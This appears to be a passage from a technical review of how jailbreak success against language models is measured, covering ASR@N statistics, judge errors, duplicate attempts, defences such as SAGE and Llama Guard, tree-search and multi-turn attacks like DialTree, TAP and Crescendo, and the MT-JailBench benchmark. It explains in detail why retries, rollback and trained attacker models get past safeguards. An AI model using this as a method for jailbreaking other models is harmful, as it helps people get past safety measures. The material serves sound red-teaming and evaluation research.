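Across all twenty combinations of attack and target, the correction never lowered ASR@50 by more than 3 points. The gap between one response and fifty survived almost intact, and for the first two targets in the table it widened. So did the change in ranking: Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 after one response and less safe after fifty. (The paper's text says that people agreed with 59% of the flags on single responses, but its corrected ASR@1 figures imply about 79%. The lower number would reduce ASR@1 further and make the gap larger.)

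However, the correction treats the flags on one request as independent. If the judge misreads responses to a particular request the same way every time, five flags are hardly better evidence than one. The correction also covers only 50 responses, where even a uniform false-flag rate of 0.1% would add no more than 5 points.

Another of their experiments is somewhat reassuring about longer series. They sent each request 1,000 times without any attack, and for the Llama 2 model the judge flagged at least one response on only 9% of requests. A uniform false-flag rate of 0.1% would have produced about 63%. Even if every flag was wrong, a uniform rate could not have been much above one in 10,000. This check is useful for any judge, but it mostly tests how well the judge classifies refusals. Attacks produce more half-finished or garbled answers, which are harder to classify.

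### An audit in which most flags were wrong

The main judge in Biroli's 10,000-attempt test of the 3B Qwen model was much less reliable. This judge, a small safety classifier called Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of responses, while a stricter classifier released with HarmBench flagged 0.3% of the same responses. Biroli labelled 500 of the responses by hand without seeing the verdicts and set aside 37 as unclear. Weighted to represent the whole test, the labels matched 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of the HarmBench classifier's.

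Granite's errors clustered on the hardest requests, where they distorted the results most. For the 20 hardest requests, Biroli judged 97 responses that Granite alone had flagged and considered only 2 harmful. Granite flagged about 1.4% of all responses to these requests. At that rate, judge error alone gives a request a 76% chance of at least one recorded success within 100 attempts and makes one practically certain within 1,000. Since the hardest requests determine the far end of an ASR@N curve, the successes recorded there can be mostly judge errors.

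According to Granite's verdicts, the attack succeeded on all 400 requests within 10,000 attempts. When Biroli required both judges to agree, the count fell to 361. That is still very high, but the stricter labels aren't enough to establish it either. Both judges flagged about 5,100 responses, and by Biroli's labels 12% of those were harmless, which makes roughly 600 errors across 400 requests. If the errors fell on requests at random, nearly four in five requests would have at least one. They are probably more concentrated than that, but we can't work out how many requests had a real success just from knowing that 88% of flags are right.

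The judges also missed harmful responses. Of the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged, Granite caught 85% and the HarmBench classifier only 30%. Biroli also checked 96 responses that both judges had passed and found 3 harmful ones. If that 3% rate held across all 3.8 million responses that both judges passed, they missed over 100,000 harmful responses, several times as many as they caught. That estimate is based on only three responses, and Biroli counted partial and degraded answers as harmful.

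Missed successes distort ASR@N less than false positives do. If a target gives ten harmful responses to a request and the judge has a 30% chance of catching each one, it misses all ten only 3% of the time. More attempts make the judge more likely to catch a real success, but also more likely to mark a harmless response as a success. For long series of attempts, a judge with a strict standard for success is therefore usually better.

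Human checking helps more, and it is practical because one confirmed success per request is enough. Hughes and colleagues had people check flagged responses in their best-of-N tests, so judge errors cast much less doubt on their results. But with a judge like Granite, a person might have to read around fifty flagged responses to a hard request before finding a harmful one.

### Judges with different definitions of success

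Judges sometimes disagree because they define harm differently. Zhang and colleagues had two judges grade the same 310,000 responses, and the two agreed on 87.6% of them. One graded whether the response carried out the harmful task. The other, a safety classifier, also flagged responses that merely restated a harmful request.

Repeated attempts can make a disagreement between judges much larger. In one test, a defence paraphrased each message before Gemma 2 9B answered, which led to many restated requests. The first judge counted 1.9% of attempts as successes and the second counted 18%. After 100 attempts per request, the first judge had recorded at least one success on 41 of 100 requests and the second on 99.

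When successes are common, repeated attempts hide disagreement between judges. For an undefended Qwen model, replacing a weaker judge with a stronger one cut the single-attempt success rate from 67% to 52%, but over repeated attempts both judges found at least one success on 98 of 100 requests.

Zhang and colleagues also graded how useful the successful responses were. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with a defence, the attack succeeded on 67 of 100 requests, but only 24 of those produced at least one response with specific, usable details. The other 43 still count towards ASR@100, so a high figure can greatly overstate what an attacker gains.

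### Duplicate attempts

Duplicate attempts, by contrast, make the target look safer than it is. If the attacker in a test sends the same message every time and the target runs at temperature 0, the test consists of one attempt copied N times. Small rounding differences on the server may change a few responses, but ASR@N will stay much closer to ASR@1 than it would against a real attacker.

Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their own experiments. One of their attacks used a single fixed message per request, and the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so repeated attempts were duplicates. Reading the saved responses didn't reveal the problem, because each one was a real model response. They noticed it only when they counted the distinct messages the attack had sent. They then set the temperature to 1 and reran all the tests.

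A later comparison suggests how misleading the original setting could be. Fixed messages were sent 100 times each to Llama 3.1 8B, protected by the SAGE defence. The attack succeeded on 59 of 100 requests at temperature 1, but on only 16 at temperature 0. Duplicate attempts don't explain all of this difference, because changing the temperature also changes which responses the model is likely to give.

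Their diagnostic divides the number of distinct responses to each request by N and reports the median over all requests. The result is 1 if every response is different and 0.01 if all 100 responses are identical. After the repair, the main tests scored between 0.97 and 1.00.

A working test can also produce a low score. Some filters return the same canned refusal whenever they block a message, so a hundred different messages can produce a hundred identical responses. A target that always refuses in the same words has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend treating a low score as a reason to investigate. Counting the distinct messages sent, as they did when they found the fault, helps distinguish a working filter from a broken test.

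A high score is not conclusive either, because a model can phrase the same refusal in many ways. Attempts can also differ for one part of a system but be duplicates for another. Zhang and colleagues put the classifier Llama Guard 3 in front of a target as a filter and sent 100 copies of a fixed message for each of 100 requests. The filter passed all the copies for 10 requests, some for 4 and none for 86. The target generated a new response whenever a message got through, but the filter received the same text each time. When the messages were randomly altered, the filter passed 2.6% of them, compared with 13.2% of the fixed ones, but at least one got through for 53 requests, compared with 14. A test that repeats one message can therefore badly underestimate how many requests an attacker can get past a filter.

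### Calculating ASR@N from stored attempts

Once a tester has stored a set of genuinely different attempts, there is no need to run a new test for every smaller N. Suppose there are n stored attempts at a request, of which k succeeded. The number of ways to choose N of them is (n choose N), and (n − k choose N) of those choices contain no success. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate

ASR@N = average over requests of { 1 − (n − k choose N) / (n choose N) }

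for any N up to n. For a request with 2 successes in 100 attempts, the chance that a random group of 10 contains at least one is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19%. The formula gives the exact average over all possible groups, so the result doesn't depend on the order in which the attempts happened to run. It says nothing about N larger than n, which is where forecasts such as SABER come in.

The formula gives the exact ASR@N for the stored attempts, but that number is misleading if the attempts are copies or the judge mislabeled them. A request with one flag in 100 attempts contributes N/100 to ASR@N, so a single false flag adds 0.1 of a success at N = 10 and a full success at N = 100.

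When N equals n, the formula reduces to the share of requests with at least one success, which can be very noisy if successes are rare. Zhang and colleagues twice ran the same test of Gemma 2 9B with SAGE. The single-attempt rate barely changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the number of requests with at least one success fell from 15 to 8. Short lists of requests also add uncertainty. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58%.

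### A defence that stops 99.8% of attempts

Developers often report the share of individual attempts that a defence stops. Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE, in which the target model assesses each request as part of its response, with Llama Guard 3 as a separate filter. On Gemma 2 9B, 99.8% of attempts failed with SAGE and 95.6% with the filter. But after 100 attempts per request, the attacker succeeded on 12 of 100 requests with SAGE and 10 with the filter.

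The distribution of successes explains this. With SAGE there were 23 successes in 10,000 attempts, or about two for each of the 12 requests. With the filter there were 444, or about 44 for each of the 10. SAGE failed on about as many requests as the filter, but far less often on each. A defence can therefore allow nearly twenty times fewer successes per attempt and still offer no clear advantage against someone who tries a hundred times.

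The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the two defences, and judge errors could also distort SAGE's 12 because it depends on so few flags. In an earlier round with the same target and defence, Zhang and colleagues graded all 22 successes. Five had no real substance, and only one request yielded usable details.

In a second example, with far more successes, the paraphrasing defence reduced the single-attempt success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 50% to 33%, but ASR@100 fell only from 95% to 93%. Someone who measured only single attempts would conclude that the defence stops a third of otherwise successful attacks, even though it would barely hinder a persistent attacker.

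Zhang and colleagues attribute part of SAGE's weakness to combining the safety check with the answer. Each new attempt produces a new safety verdict as well as a new response, so an attacker can keep trying until the check fails. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the number of requests lost on Gemma from 12 to 0 with SAGE, but only from 10 to 9 with the separate filter. They recommend screening in a separate call with a fixed verdict, although they did not measure how much this would delay responses or increase refusals of harmless requests.

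### Success once or success every time

Monteuuis and colleagues can apply their stricter standard, under which all k verdicts must be "harmful", both during and after an attack. During the attack, they save a message only if it works k times. Afterwards, they require the judge to flag it k times. In tests of four attacks on five open models, requiring ten flags instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, partly because the paper gives the number of requests as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another.

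Setting the judge's temperature to 0 eliminated the drop, so the drop came from the judge changing its verdicts. A judge at temperature 0 is more consistent, but it may make the same mistake every time.

Evaluators can judge each response more than once when measuring ASR@N, because this repeats the verdict without repeating the attack. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent even on the same response, requiring it to flag a response twice cuts the error rate to one in a million. The chance of at least one false success in 1,000 harmless responses then falls from 63% to 0.1%. Only a different judge or a person can catch errors that the judge repeats every time it reads the same text.

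ASR@N measures whether an attacker who keeps trying can succeed at least once in N attempts. Requiring the attack itself to succeed on all k attempts measures its reliability, which matters if someone publishes a jailbreak for others to copy. If a request succeeds with probability p on each attempt, k independent attempts all succeed with probability p^k. As k grows, the average of p^k over requests falls towards the share of requests that always succeed, while ASR@N rises with N towards the share that can succeed at all.

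Attacks can rank in opposite orders depending on whether one attempt or every attempt must succeed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations overtook ADV-LLM when one success was enough. But according to SABER's fits for the same tests, ten attempts would all succeed on about 9% of requests with ADV-LLM and 0.3% with random alterations. A developer should therefore address ADV-LLM first if the main worry is casual users copying a reliable method, and random alterations first if it is a single determined attacker.

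## Conversation as a tree: how DialTree models a branching attack

Most of the attacks described so far fit into a single message, so repeating one means starting over. When an attack takes several messages, rolling back to an earlier point in the conversation can take far fewer messages than restarting, and a simple model of conversation shows how many fewer.

Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, treat an attack as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices with partly random results. It has four ingredients:

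- The state is the request together with the conversation so far.
- The action is the attacker's next message.
- The transition is the target's reply, which is partly random.
- The reward comes from the judge. It is 1 if any reply in the conversation fulfills the request and 0 otherwise.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. This is nearly true of a language model, whose only input is the current conversation. It stops being true if the service around the model remembers earlier conversations or monitors for repeated refusals.

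Each state has a value, which here is the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds from it. For the best possible attacker,

V(s) = max over messages of { average over replies of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state after the reply. V is 1 once the judge records a success and 0 if the conversation runs out of turns first.

A single run is one path through these states, and restarts add paths that share only the empty conversation. In a tree search, paths can share later states too, so the attacker can try many continuations from a good state without having to reach it again each time.

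### Restarts against rollback

Suppose the visitor to the crossword site has to get past three stages: an explanation of clues, a hint and a confirmed guess. Each message has a 20% chance of getting past its stage, and after a refusal, no later message in that conversation can succeed. An attempt therefore has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of success. That chance rises to 4% after the visitor passes the first stage and 20% after the second.

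An attacker who restarts after each failure sends a first message in every attempt, a second in 20% of attempts and a third in 4%, for an average of 1.24 messages per attempt. One success takes 125 attempts on average, or 125 × 1.24 = 155 messages. An attacker who rolls back to the last good state never repeats a completed stage, so the average total is 15 messages, five for each of the three stages.

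For k stages that each have probability p, the average numbers of messages are

restarts: (1 − p^k) / ((1 − p) · p^k)

rollback: k / p

| Stages | Chance of passing each | Messages with restarts | Messages with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20% | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 20% | 155 | 15 |
| 5 | 20% | 3,905 | 25 |
| 3 | 50% | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 80% | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The difference is just as large when the number of queries is fixed. With 30 messages and three stages that each have a 20% chance of success, an attacker who rolls back succeeds 96% of the time, compared with 17% for one who restarts.

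ASR@1 does not measure this weakness. A single-stage target that attackers break 0.8% of the time has the same ASR@1 as the three-stage target. On average, breaking the single-stage target takes 125 messages with or without rollback, while breaking the three-stage target with rollback takes 15.

### When the advantage shrinks

In the table, rollback gains nothing with only one stage and little when each stage is easy. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trains one AI agent to jailbreak another, provides a real example of the first case. On the hardest tasks, attackers limited to one message reached a peak success rate of 73.1% in training, compared with 77.4% for attackers allowed three turns. The single-message attacker settled on short, direct messages, so it had hardly any intermediate progress to return to.

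The example also assumes that a refusal ruins the rest of the conversation. If earlier refusals had no effect on the target's later replies, the attacker could retry in the same conversation, which would also take 15 messages. Rollback helps to the extent that a refusal in the history makes another more likely.

Stages may also depend on each other. Suppose half the conversations that pass the first stage are dead ends where the second stage never succeeds, while in the other half it succeeds 40% of the time. The second stage's average success rate is still 20%, and restarting still takes 155 messages. But an attacker who only rolls back one step gets stuck in a dead end half the time. An attacker who abandons a state after five refusals and returns to the start needs about 24 messages on average. Some search methods, such as Go-Explore, keep an archive of visited states so they can return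 to any of them.

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) describes a similar trap in a working attack that keeps a new turn only if its risk score beats the best so far. Some conversations scored between 80 and 100 without succeeding. Almost no later turn could beat that score, so the attack used up its remaining retries on turns it then rejected. In most combinations of benchmark and target, these conversations were less likely than average to go on to succeed.

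Finally, the attacker may be unable to restore a state and have to rebuild it by resending the opening messages. If the target reliably repeats its earlier replies, rebuilding raises the average in the three-stage example from 15 messages to 27. If the target generates new replies each time, the attacker can fail at the earlier stages again, and the average returns to 155.

### Training an attacker on a tree

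Guo and colleagues' method, DialTree, uses the tree to train an attacking model. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 397 example conversations so that it would take part in attacks and write each turn as private reasoning followed by a message. The target never sees the reasoning or the request. The attacker then practised on 500 requests against a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters.

For each practice request, the program builds a tree. The attacker writes four different messages from every active state of the conversation, and each reply from the target creates a new state. A safety classifier checks the replies, and a branch ends when the attack succeeds. The tree can be up to five turns deep.

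Without limits, the fifth turn alone would have 4⁵ = 1,024 states. The program therefore prunes badly formatted turns and messages that a second classifier labels off topic. If more than 32 states remain after a turn, it keeps 32 at random. This cap limits a five-turn tree to 340 messages instead of 1,364.

The attacker learns by comparing the paths in a tree. Each path scores 1 if it succeeded and 0 if not, and the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average from each score. If 8 of 32 paths succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before scaling. Training then makes the messages on successful paths more likely and those on failed paths less likely.

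Paths share openings, so each opening's total is the sum of the scores of all its continuations. An opening with six successes in eight continuations totals +4, while one with none in eight totals −2. The attacker can therefore learn which openings lead to good states without separately estimating each state's value.

This training initially failed because penalizing unsuccessful conversations also penalized the markers that separate reasoning from messages. Within 40 training steps, nearly every conversation was malformed. Guo and colleagues fixed this by exempting the markers from the penalty.

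DialTree attacked twelve target models with 200 HarmBench requests, using one conversation of up to five turns per request. A GPT-4o judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. DialTree succeeded on 81.5% of requests on average, compared with 37.3% for X-Teaming, the best rival. Its success rate was 90% on GPT-4.1-mini, 71% on Claude 4 Sonnet and 53.5% on GPT-oss-20B, the most resistant target. Newer models have since replaced these targets, so the comparison between methods is now more useful than the rates.

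DialTree branched its conversations only during training. Guo and colleagues turned the tree search off for the test to limit the number of messages, so the 81.5% is an ASR@1 from single, unbranched conversations. On ten of the targets, the attacker needed an average of only 2.8 messages per request. Training took up to 1.7 million messages (500 requests, ten passes and at most 340 messages per tree), but these went to a small model that an attacker could run privately.

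With five attempts per request, DialTree's success rate on Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 71% to 96.5%. If each attempt had the same 71% chance of success on every request, the rate would have reached 99.8%, so a few requests were much harder than the rest.

### How much the tree contributed

To isolate the effect of the tree, Guo and colleagues trained a second attacker on separate conversations, with the same settings and 200 practice requests. The tree in this comparison branched two ways instead of four. Across ten targets, the average success rate was 43.9% before any practice, 68.8% after training on separate conversations, and 77.3% after training on trees. Practice therefore accounts for about three quarters of the improvement and the tree for about one quarter.

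The tree also needed fewer practice messages. Thirty-two separate five-turn conversations take up to 160 messages, but a tree that splits in two at every turn reaches 32 endings with 62 messages.

The attacker trained on trees did better on nine targets and tied on the tenth, but all ten targets apparently faced the same two trained attackers, so one lucky training run could have raised every result. When Guo and colleagues repeated DialTree's training with five random seeds, the standard deviation on five commercial targets ranged from 3 to 11 points. An advantage of 8.5 points is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

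Pruning mattered more than branching. On three targets, the full method averaged 76%. The average fell to 66% when the attacker learned from pruned separate conversations instead of a tree, and to 51% when it learned from a tree without format or topic pruning. Practice conversations became more varied as the number of branches per state rose from one to four, but less varied at eight, when many messages were similar.

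### Planning ahead without a tree

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, use the same state-action model but split the attacker into two levels, an approach called hierarchical reinforcement learning. The upper level reads the conversation and chooses an approach for the next turn, and the lower level writes the message. A learned value function estimates how much harm a state is likely to lead to later, so a harmless-looking turn can receive credit for setting up a successful one.

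During training, the attacker drafts several messages but sends only one, usually the one with the highest estimated value. DialTree instead sends the alternatives and learns from the target's replies. This takes more messages but doesn't depend on an estimate that may be wrong. Neither method searches a tree during testing.

Adding the upper level raised the attacker's success rate on HarmBench requests from 31.2% to 75.2% against Llama 3.1 8B. In this test, the target saw only the latest message. When Belaire and colleagues showed it the whole conversation, the full attacker's rate fell to 62.5%, and the rate for a rival method, WildTeaming, fell from 65% to 10.3%. Against GPT-5.4-mini, the full attacker did better when the target saw the whole conversation, succeeding 41% of the time instead of 35%. A test that hides the history from the target can therefore overstate or understate how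 often an attack would succeed in a real dialogue.

Belaire and colleagues call these results ASR@5, but the 5 refers to turns in one conversation, not to separate attempts. Guo and colleagues call the equivalent measurement ASR@1. Both groups tested X-Teaming on Llama 3.1 8B with up to five turns and got similar results, 41% and 43%. A reader who compared only the labels would think that Belaire and colleagues had allowed the attacker five times as many attempts.

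*SEMA* (2026) simplifies the problem further by training an attacker to write all its messages in advance, without reading the target's replies. This avoids searching over possible replies, but the attacker cannot react to an unexpectedly useful one.

### Searching against the target itself

TAP, the attack in Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues' *Tree of Attacks* (2023), does use its tree against the target. Each branch is a new draft of a single message, which the target receives in an empty conversation, so TAP doesn't need to restore an earlier dialogue state. In each round, an attacking model writes four variations of each draft, an evaluator discards the ones that are off topic, and the rest go to the target. The ten drafts with the highest-scoring replies are kept for the next round.

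Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 requests and sent an average of 22.5 messages per request, including those on branches it later dropped. Without branching, it sent 33.1 messages per request but succeeded on only 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated this version 40 times. So few messages across 40 repeats mean that a typical repeat ended after one or two, probably because an unbranched line ends as soon as the evaluator rejects its only draft. The comparison therefore shows how easily a single line fails under TAP's rules, and the gap might be smaller if the attacker could redraft a rejected message.

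A tree search can waste trials on an easy target. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) found that attacks of all kinds succeeded 85% of the time on Llama Scout. TAP, a tree-search attack, took 25.4 trials per request and succeeded on 96% of requests. Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, took 9.4 trials per request and succeeded on all of them.

*Tempest*, by Zhou and Arel (2025), searches over actual dialogue states. At each turn, it writes several alternative next messages for each active conversation, scores the replies for partial compliance and keeps the most promising branches. It also applies what worked in one branch to the others. Against GPT-4, its success rate rose from 41% with one branch to 97% with five.

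Zhou and Arel count Tempest's whole search as one attempt, although it takes about 48 messages. An attempt with GOAT, a competing method that follows a single conversation, takes 6 messages and succeeds 46.6% of the time. Ten GOAT attempts succeed on 87.9% of requests and take 60 messages by Zhou and Arel's count. They describe this as less efficient than Tempest.

That figure, however, counts all ten of GOAT's attempts even if the first one works. An attacker who stopped at the first success would send between 15 and 35 messages on average, given GOAT's success rates after one and ten attempts. Zhou and Arel also describe Tempest's 48 messages as the number per successful attack, which may leave out failed searches. Tempest succeeded on more requests, but these figures don't show that it used fewer messages. *MT-JailBench* (2026) avoids this problem by giving five multi-turn attacks the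 same budget.

In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) did match token budgets when they compared a branching search with Petri, an auditing tool in which a model explores one conversation at a time and decides when to roll back. At each turn, their search tried two messages from each of four conversation states and kept four of the eight results. Over 12 turns, this produced 96 replies, including those on discarded branches. The targets were three Gemma 3 models, and the judge scored 18 kinds of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy and blackmail, from 0 to 1.

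Even when the branching search chose the four survivors at random, its average highest judge score per audit was above Petri's, by 0.24 on the smallest model and 0.15 on the other two. Since Petri can already roll back, much of this gain probably comes from keeping several states at once, which protects the search against dead ends. Petri's model may also be poor at deciding when to roll back. Because only the highest score in each audit counts, judge errors may have inflated these averages, which are not success rates.

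Choosing the survivors by estimated value added another 0.06 to 0.10. Jao and Lampinen estimated this value with a value probe, a simple formula that predicts the judge's scores in later turns from the target's internal activity. Asking Claude Opus 4.8 to rank the branches worked about as well but took 288 extra judge calls per audit. A developer can use the probe on its own model. An outside attacker who sees only the replies can't use it, but could still use the random version, which accounted for most of the improvement over Petri.

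## MT-JailBench: how much success comes from retries, restarts and rollback

In theory, rollback can save an attacker many messages. Results from published attacks are poor evidence of how much it saves in practice, because each attack has its own judge, query budget and rules for handling a refusal. One attack may succeed more often than another because its messages are better or just because it sends more of them.

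*MT-JailBench*, a benchmark that researchers at UC Berkeley and other institutions released in May 2026, compares five multi-turn attacks under shared conditions. It divides each attack into five modules, which testers can swap between attacks:

- The attack strategy is the general plan, such as a persona or a sequence of topics.
- Prompt generation writes the messages, either all in advance or one at a time.
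- Prompt refinement rewrites a message that failed.
- The evaluation function is the judge.
- Flow control decides what to do after each reply: advance to the next turn, retry the current one, return to the first turn or another earlier one, or stop.

The benchmark's formulas imply that a retry replaces the failed message with a reworded one and samples a new response, with the target's earlier refusal removed from its context.

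### Fifty messages or ten

MT-JailBench tested all five attacks on 159 HarmBench requests against four targets. An open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote the attackers' messages, and GPT-4o judged the replies, using instructions that differed between attacks. Conversations lasted up to five turns. The generous setting allowed up to 50 messages to the target per request and let each attack search much as its designers intended. The limited setting allowed ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

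The table gives the success rate with 50 messages, then with ten.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% → 79.3% | 24.1% → 24.8% | 72.3% → 73.0% | 61.0% → 57.9% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% → 79.3% | 71.1% → 65.4% | 92.5% → 92.5% | 93.1% → 88.7% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% → 80.5% | 81.1% → 45.9% | 97.5% → 84.3% | 83.7% → 62.9% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% → 71.7% | 56.6% → 31.8% | 89.9% → 69.2% | 76.6% → 45.3% |
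| ActorBreaker | 64.8% → 30.8% | 35.2% → 15.1% | 59.8% → 23.9% | 52.2% → 25.2% |

Most of this pattern comes from how each attack responds to failure. Crescendo rewords its message if the target refuses and otherwise moves on. It never starts over, so it can make little use of 50 messages. It scored 5 points higher on GPT-4o with the smaller budget, but chance often produces a difference that large with 159 requests. Foot-in-the-Door, which starts with a harmless question and escalates in small steps, also stays in one conversation. After a refusal, it inserts an intermediate step or asks the target to bring its last reply closer to the message.

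ActorBreaker builds each conversation around an "actor" connected with the request. If the conversation fails, ActorBreaker restarts with another actor, while X-Teaming restarts with a new strategy. Both lost a large share of their successes when limited to one conversation per request.

Chain of Attack scores each reply by how close its meaning is to the harmful goal. It compares that score with the scores of the previous reply and of a reply generated without the conversation. The attack advances if the new score is higher than both, goes back if it is lower than both, and otherwise retries. It continues until it succeeds or runs out of messages, so a higher message limit gives it more chances to succeed.

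Restarting with new actors raised ActorBreaker's success rate on GPT-5 from 15.1% of requests with one actor to 35.2% with five. If every request had the same 15.1% chance of success on each attempt, five actors would have succeeded on 56%. As with single-message attacks, some requests are much harder than others.

### The same attacks under three judges

The researchers then counted the successes from the generous setting again, accepting one only if three judges agreed. One judge uses a five-point scale and had scored Crescendo, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming in the original count. The other two score yes or no and came from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door.

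On GPT-5, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 71.1% to 12.0%. Across the four target models, its rate fell by 59 to 69 percentage points and Chain of Attack's by 42 to 60, while Crescendo's fell by only 5 to 9. The table shows the combined effect of the budget and the judge on the GPT-5 results.

| Attack | 50 messages, own judge | 10 messages, own judge | 50 messages, all three judges | 10 messages, all three judges |
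|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

The two yes-or-no judges gave similar success rates for most attacks. But for Foot-in-the-Door, Chain of Attack's judge counted less than half as many successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge. The researchers suspect that a judge designed for one attack can become too lenient towards it.

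The 12.0% may be too low, though. An attack stops when its own judge records a success, so Foot-in-the-Door often stopped at a response that another judge rejected. With a stricter judge, it would have continued and might have obtained a more harmful response. The three judges may also share some errors, because all of them are GPT-4o with different instructions.

Using one judge for every attack does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share s of requests, and the judge catches a share c of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures. With one response per request, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

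c · s + f · (1 − s)

Two attacks that both succeed half the time can get different scores from a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge has c = 0.9 and f = 0.3 on the first attack's responses, it reports a 60% success rate. If it has c = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the second's, it reports 46%. It is plausible that c and f differ between attacks, because attacks that confuse the target with strings of nonsense may produce more garbled answers, which judges often misread.

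The choice of judge can also change which model appears safer. In Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight judges, the HarmBench classifier gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier had missed many answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews, and the moderation tool had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

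### Which attack is strongest

With ten messages and all three judges, Crescendo had the highest success rate on three targets: 67.3% on GPT-4o, 63.5% on Llama 3 70B and 45.9% on Llama 3 8B. X-Teaming was second on all three and first on GPT-5. Crescendo had been last on GPT-5 by the original count.

This ranking depends on the message budget, however. With 50 messages and the same three judges, X-Teaming beat Crescendo on every target, by 7 to 19 points. X-Teaming is therefore a better stand-in for a persistent attacker, although Crescendo is still the better choice for a short test.

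The stricter count also changes how much the larger budget seems to help. Averaged over the four targets, cutting the budget from 50 messages to ten lowered the success rates of ActorBreaker and X-Teaming by about 17 points each, Chain of Attack by 6, and Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door by less than 2. Chain of Attack had lost 20 points according to its own judge, so most of its apparent benefit from a longer search came from responses that at least one other judge rejected. ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, the attacks that restart, lost the most, which suggests that restarts contributed more than Chain of Attack's backtracking.

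Even if a test controls the budget and judge, its results aren't comparable with those of other tests. In MT-JailBench, Crescendo succeeded on 79.3% of requests to GPT-4o with ten messages. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, it succeeded on 4.4% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o with up to 20 messages, even with the larger of two attacking models. The two tests used different attacking models and judges, and probably different implementations of Crescendo. The budget can't explain the gap, because the test with the lower rate allowed more messages.

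### Better messages, or more runs

To see which modules matter most, *MT-JailBench* started with Crescendo and replaced one module at a time with its counterpart from another attack. It used GPT-4o as the target and allowed 20 messages per request. Replacing prompt generation lowered the success rate substantially, while replacing refinement or flow control changed it moderately. Crescendo and X-Teaming both write each message after reading the previous reply, which may be why they did well.

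MT-JailBench then combined Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control to make CrescendoX, which beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 targets. On GPT-5 it reached 38.7%, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for X-Teaming. Crescendo did better on the other two targets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The module tests don't measure the effect of rollback or restarts. To make the modules compatible, MT-JailBench replaced Chain of Attack's backtracking with retries and turned restarts off, so every version it compared could only advance, retry or stop.

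A separate experiment did allow repeated runs. It compared Crescendo's prompt generation, which followed one fixed strategy, with X-Teaming's, which used a different prepared strategy in each run. Both versions used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. The researchers ran each version 15 times, dropping each request once it had succeeded. Crescendo's messages varied between runs only because the attacking model sampled its words randomly at a temperature of 1.2.

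Crescendo's version, which relied on random variation within one strategy, reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming's version, which used an explicit list of strategies, climbed more slowly but ended at a similar level.

The strategy list also added little variety. MT-JailBench measured how similar in meaning the messages were between runs, with higher scores for closer matches. For opening messages to Llama 3 70B, X-Teaming averaged 0.756 and Crescendo 0.784, so X-Teaming's openings were slightly more varied. Averaged over all turns, both scored 0.784. Conversations that began differently seem to have converged as they approached the same harmful goal.

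Testers can therefore get much of the benefit of repeated attacks without inventing new strategies. A varied list of strategies may still help, since Crescendo's generator was stronger to begin with, which may have made up for less variety. A fairer test would run X-Teaming's generator 15 times with one strategy and 15 times with different ones.

In a related test, *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, compares three versions of X-Teaming under the same limits on turns and retries. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 54% with a fixed strategy, 64% with adaptive optimization and 82% with an agent making the decisions. Planning can therefore help even without more turns or retries. But each version differed from the previous one in several ways, so the results do not isolate the value of having more strategies.

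### What the limited setting changed

The gap between 50 messages and ten is not a measure of rollback, or of any other single feature, because the limited setting changed several things at once:

| Attack | Generous setting | Limited setting |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 10 retries per turn | 3 retries per turn |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 3 prepared message sequences | 1 sequence |
| Chain of Attack | 3 prepared sequences, 5 rewrites per retry | 1 sequence, 3 rewrites per retry |
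| X-Teaming | 10 strategies, 3 retries per turn | 1 strategy, 3 retries per turn |
| ActorBreaker | 5 actors | 1 actor |

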